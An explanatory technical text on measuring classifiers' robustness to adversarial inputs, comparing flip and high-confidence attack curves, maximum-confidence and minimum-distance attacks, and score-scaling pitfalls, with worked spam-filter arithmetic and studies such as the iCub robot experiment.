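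The targets should include every confidence at which the system changes what it does. If a filter delivers files without review only when it is 90% confident that they are benign, 90% has to be one of the targets.

Suppose the mail filter, with a threshold of 0 and an L2 weight norm of 3, faces three malicious files that score 0.4, 3.5 and 8. The attacker can edit the features directly and without limits, so each distance is the starting score plus logit(c), divided by 3:

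| Starting score | Starting confidence in "malicious" | Flip | 95% "benign" | 99% "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 0.133 | 1.115 | 1.665 |
| 3.5 | 97.1% | 1.167 | 2.148 | 2.698 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.667 | 3.648 | 4.198 |

Counting the distances within each budget gives the points of the three curves:

| L2 budget | Files flipped | Files at 95% "benign" | Files at 99% "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
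| 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 1.2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 2.2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2.7 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3.7 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 4.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At a budget of 1.2, the same test could support a report that the attacker succeeds two times in three or that it never succeeds, depending on whether success means flipping the filter's decision or reaching 99% confidence.

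Because this score is linear, the three curves have the same shape. The 95% and 99% curves are the flip curve moved to the right by 0.981 and 1.532. On a trained network the spacing will vary, either because the score is nonlinear or because the attack works less well at the higher targets. For any classifier, a change that reaches 99% also reaches 95%, so if the 99% curve ever rises above the 95% curve, the 95% attack has missed a change that works, and the tester should copy the better result to the 95% curve.

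Three files can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too few to measure a filter's robustness. With 1,000 independent files and a success rate near 50%, sampling error is about three percentage points either way. Using a weak attack adds a separate error, which always makes the measured success rate too low.

### Security evaluation curves and the iCub robot

Biggio and Roli call a plot of a classifier's performance against attack strength a "security evaluation curve". They illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on unmodified inputs but loses accuracy quickly under attack, so an operator who expects attacks may prefer the other.

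Two curves can also cross while both classifiers are under attack. Suppose every file has a flip distance of 1 on filter A, while on filter B half the files have a distance of 0.5 and half have a distance of 2. At a budget of 0.75, the attacker flips nothing on A and half the files on B. At 1.5, the attacker flips everything on A and still only half the files on B. Which filter looks more robust therefore depends on the budget tested. The mean distance is 1 for A and 1.25 for B, so ranking by the mean would favour B and hide that it is weaker against small changes.

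*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises extending the curve to a budget large enough for the attack to reach 100% success.

 

An attacker with an unlimited budget could replace the file with a genuine benign one, so a flip curve that levels off below 100% points to a faulty attack, unless the rules on editing forbid such a replacement. The same check works for a 99% target if the filter classifies at least one genuine benign file as benign with at least 99% confidence. Otherwise, the target may be unreachable at any budget, as with the score 3·tanh(x).

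In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues drew security evaluation curves for iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognize household objects. A deep network pretrained on ImageNet turns each 128 × 128 colour image into 4,096 features. A separate support vector machine for each object computes a score from those features, and the robot names the object with the highest score. When a person corrects the robot, it updates only the support vector machines, because retraining the whole network would take too much computing power.

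They compared three versions of the final classifier: a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, and an RBF SVM that rejects an image if no object gets a positive score. An RBF score falls as an input moves away from the training data, so this rule should reject images unlike any the robot has seen. They used training and test sets of 2,800 images for 28 objects, and 700 images for a subset of seven. At each L2 budget, the attack raised the wrong object's score as far above the right one's as it could.

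Accuracy fell at a similar rate for the linear and RBF versions. It usually fell more slowly for the rejecting version, and at small budgets it rose. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images land far from all the training data, where the classifier rejects them. Rejecting an attack presumably counts as a correct answer. At larger budgets, the altered images' features moved in among those of the wrong object, and rejection stopped helping. A stricter rejection rule, which made each SVM miss 5% more of its own object's images, improved security significantly but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

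Even at the budgets that defeated rejection, the changes were hard to see. Biggio and Roli, summarizing the experiment, say the changes become barely visible only above an L2 size of about 150 to 200. Each image has 49,152 pixel values running from 0 to 255, so a size of 200 is equivalent to changing every value by 0.9.

Melis and colleagues also traced the weakness to the network. They changed images by an L2 distance of 10 and measured how far the 4,096 features moved. Random changes moved them by 0.022 on average, and adversarial changes by 2.386, over 100 times as far. Adjusting the SVMs cannot separate two images whose features have become indistinguishable, so the researchers concluded that a full repair would require retraining the network.

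### Maximum confidence or minimum distance

An attack that stopped just past the boundary could have made iCub's rejection rule look much better than it was, because many of the attack's images would have landed in the regions the rule rejects. Biggio and Roli have this kind of case in mind when they call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace the idea to early work that looked for tiny changes to study how unstable deep networks were. In their view, minimal changes measure a classifier's average sensitivity, while maximum-confidence attacks support a security statement of the form "if the change is no larger than ε, performance drops by no more than δ".

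That statement holds only for the attacks the tester ran, because a stronger attack could cause a bigger drop. Biggio and Roli also cite Carlini and Wagner's success against earlier defences as evidence for maximum-confidence attacks. This evidence is mixed for defensive distillation, because Carlini and Wagner's main attack used κ = 0, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, while their transfer attacks needed high confidence.

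*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) argues the opposite, that minimum-distance attacks are better suited to evaluation because one run gives the accuracy at every budget. This is right for flips if the distances are the true minima, because sorting them reproduces the whole flip curve. The complaint about averages then applies only to reports that give just the mean.

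Finding the true minima is harder than searching within a fixed budget, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the change, and the attacker can enforce that limit by shrinking any change that is too large. In a minimum-distance attack, the constraint is on the classifier's answer, and the attacker has no equally simple way to enforce it.

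Their own attack gets round this by combining the two. At each step it does the following:

1. Take a step of set length along the gradient of the loss.
2. If the current input already fools the classifier, reduce the allowed length of the total change by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the total change to exactly that length.

On the example file, the attack starts from a length of 1 and first crosses the boundary after four steps, at a length of 1.216. It then moves back and forth across the boundary. An increase of 5% followed by a decrease of 5% leaves the length 0.25% shorter, so the successful changes gradually shrink. After 36 steps the smallest is 1.168, and the true minimum is 1.167. To aim for 95% confidence, the tester only has to replace "fools the classifier" with "scores −2.944 or less" in step 2. Rony and colleagues report that on 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack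 took less than ten minutes and the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours.

The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* also maximizes confidence within a budget that it keeps adjusting, so the two camps are closer in practice than one would expect from their arguments.

A list of flip distances still gives little information about higher targets, because each flip distance is only a lower limit on the distance to a higher target. For example, on the score 3·tanh(x), an input at x = 1 has a flip distance of 1, but an attacker can never reach 99% confidence. On a linear score with the same starting value and flip distance, the attacker reaches 99% at a distance of 3.01. Biggio and Roli are therefore right that testing only for flips leaves out something that matters to security. An evaluator can fix this by doing a separate minimum-distance run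 for each target.

The choice between the methods then depends mostly on how much compute each one needs. With three targets and twenty budgets, the tester needs three minimum-distance runs or twenty maximum-confidence runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a binary search over budgets for each input reduces the compute needed for the maximum-confidence method. If only one budget matters, a single maximum-confidence run at that budget is simpler and may well be a stronger test.

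### Current practice

Most published evaluations of image classifiers report less than this. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), researchers commonly run a predefined set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, at a single budget and for a selection of norms. A fixed set also takes a fixed amount of computing time, so testers can't get an approximate answer with less time or a better answer with more.

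The paper proposes choosing a set of minimum-distance attacks to fit the number of queries the tester can make. Each attack supplies distances, so the result is a whole curve, and more queries can only tighten it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on most defences at every query limit. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a benchmark of methods for shrinking networks, also argues for minimum-distance attacks because they produce the curve in a single run. It warns that a result from one attack is often unreliable, and that default settings may not be the strongest.

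*Adversarial Frontiers* plots accuracy against the size of the change, so its curves are flip curves. To get a 95% curve for a binary filter, a tester can add 2.944 to the score and then use the same kind of attack set.

### Comparing models whose scores differ in scale

A 95% target can be easy to reach on one model and nearly unreachable on another that makes the same decisions, because the difficulty depends on the scale of the scores. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* when they tried to measure how easily an attacker can turn one confident answer into the opposite one. They require the model to be confident in both answers. They argue that a self-driving car that is only 55% sure of a green light should stop anyway, so the dangerous case is a change from 99% "red" to 99% "green".

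If the starting confidence must be at least 95%, the file that scores 0.4 drops out of the worked example. At a budget of 2.7, the attacker then gets one file out of two to 95% "benign", instead of two out of three. A report should therefore state which files it left out.

Smith and colleagues measure an attack by the number of inputs it changes, however large each change is. For logistic regression on inputs between 0 and 1, changing one input moves the score by at most the absolute value of its weight. The tester adds up these absolute values, starting with the largest, until the total covers the gap between the two confidence levels. If the levels were fixed, a developer could make the classifier look perfectly safe by shrinking its weights until its confidence never reached 95%. Smith and colleagues therefore set the two levels at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the classifier's scores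 on its training data.

Suppose those percentiles are −5 and 5 for the mail filter. The gap is 10 and the weight norm is 3, so crossing the gap takes an L2 change of 10/3 = 3.33. If a vendor halves all the scores, the gap becomes 5 and the weight norm becomes 1.5, so the required change is still 3.33. With fixed levels of 5% and 95%, the same halving would double the required change, from 1.96 to 3.93.

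They mainly study the Gaussian process classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, as in a kernel machine. For each input feature, they prove an upper limit on how far changing that feature can move the score from any starting point. They then add these limits, largest first, until the total covers the gap in score that an attack must cross. Every successful attack must change at least as many features as the number of limits added. In one artificial test with eight features, the gap was 0.321 and no single feature could move the score by more than 0.220, so an attacker had to change at least two.

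On small 8 × 8 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, of which they used 43 pixels, the Gaussian process classifier required at least three changed pixels at over 80% accuracy. Logistic regression could guarantee only two, at about 70% accuracy. On full-size images of 0s and 1s with 475 usable pixels, the guarantee depended on the lengthscale, which sets how far apart two images can be and still count as similar:

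| Lengthscale | Accuracy | Gap between the percentiles | Pixels an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.154 | 90.5% | 12.525 | at least 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.916 | at least 76 |
| 21.544 | 100% | 3.534 | at least 44 |
| 46.416 | 99.0% | 2.541 | at least 58 |

These numbers are guaranteed minimums, so the true ones could be higher. For a different setting of the same kind of classifier, the guarantee was three pixels and an attack succeeded with five, so the guarantee was close to the true limit. The method gave less protection on other data. For a spam filter with 57 inputs, neither kind of classifier was guaranteed to avoid a confident error when a single input was changed.

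The 2019 preprint incorrectly gives 2.94 as the change in score needed to go from a probability of 0.05 to 0.95, an error that matters to anyone who uses fixed levels. The correct change is logit(0.95) − logit(0.05) = 2.944 + 2.944 = 5.89, while 2.94 is the change from 0.5 to 0.95. A gap of 2.94 centred on zero, as in the preprint's illustration, covers only probabilities from 19% to 81%. Smith and colleagues (2023) repeat the figure of 2.94 in a caption of the published version.

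The preprint also uses it to conclude that an attacker must change at least three pixels to fool a logistic regression whose two largest weights are 1.26 and 1.14. With the correct gap, the attacker must change at least six, because five pixels can move the score by at most 1.26 + 4 × 1.14 = 5.82. The published version leaves this example out. The error doesn't affect the pixel counts in the table, which use the percentile gaps.

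Percentiles have a weakness too, because they depend on the proportion of malicious files in the training data. If that proportion is below 5%, the 95th percentile may be the score of a benign file, and the "confident" starting point is then not malicious. Taking percentiles within each class avoids this. Percentile levels also don't correspond to any probability on which the operator acts, so they suit a comparison between two designs, but a test of one deployed filter should use the confidence levels in that filter's rules.

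### Common errors and their direction

Stopping an attack at the decision boundary overstates a filter's robustness at high confidence. In the worked example, such an attack would produce the correct flip curve but record no successes at 95% confidence at any budget, although a budget of 2.7 is enough to reach 95% on two of the three files. Treating the flip rate as the rate of confident errors understates robustness, and would report three successes at that budget instead of two.

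When gradients vanish, the attack stalls before it finds changes that would reach the confidence target, so the filter looks more robust than it is at every target. Rony and colleagues rescale the gradient to a fixed length at every step, which helps until the gradient rounds to zero. Having the attack follow the score instead is safer still.

Using a fixed constant to weigh misclassification against distance can distort a comparison in the same direction. In Rony and colleagues' runs of the Carlini-Wagner attack on handwritten digits, the best constant ranged from about 0.0005 to 32 across images, and adversarially trained networks often needed a higher one. If a tester uses one low constant for every network, more attacks will fail on the adversarially trained network, and the test will exaggerate the benefit of the training.

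Using the same κ for classifiers with different numbers of classes can understate or overstate their robustness at a stated confidence. κ = 5 guarantees 99.3% confidence with two classes but only 13% with 1,000, so a tester who calls both results "99% confident errors" makes the larger classifier look less robust than it is. Guaranteeing 95% confidence with 1,000 classes takes κ = 9.85. If the tester applies that value to a binary filter, the attacker has to reach 99.995% confidence, which makes the filter look more robust at 95% than it is.

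Rescaling the scores between two tests changes the results at every confidence target above one half. Dividing the mail filter's scores by 2 raises the three distances for 95% to 2.096, 3.130 and 4.630. At a budget of 2.7, the attacker now reaches the target on one file instead of two, so the filter seems to have improved. Multiplying the scores has the opposite effect. The flip distances stay at 0.133, 1.167 and 2.667 in both cases, so comparing the flip curves from before and after shows that the filter's decisions are no harder to change.
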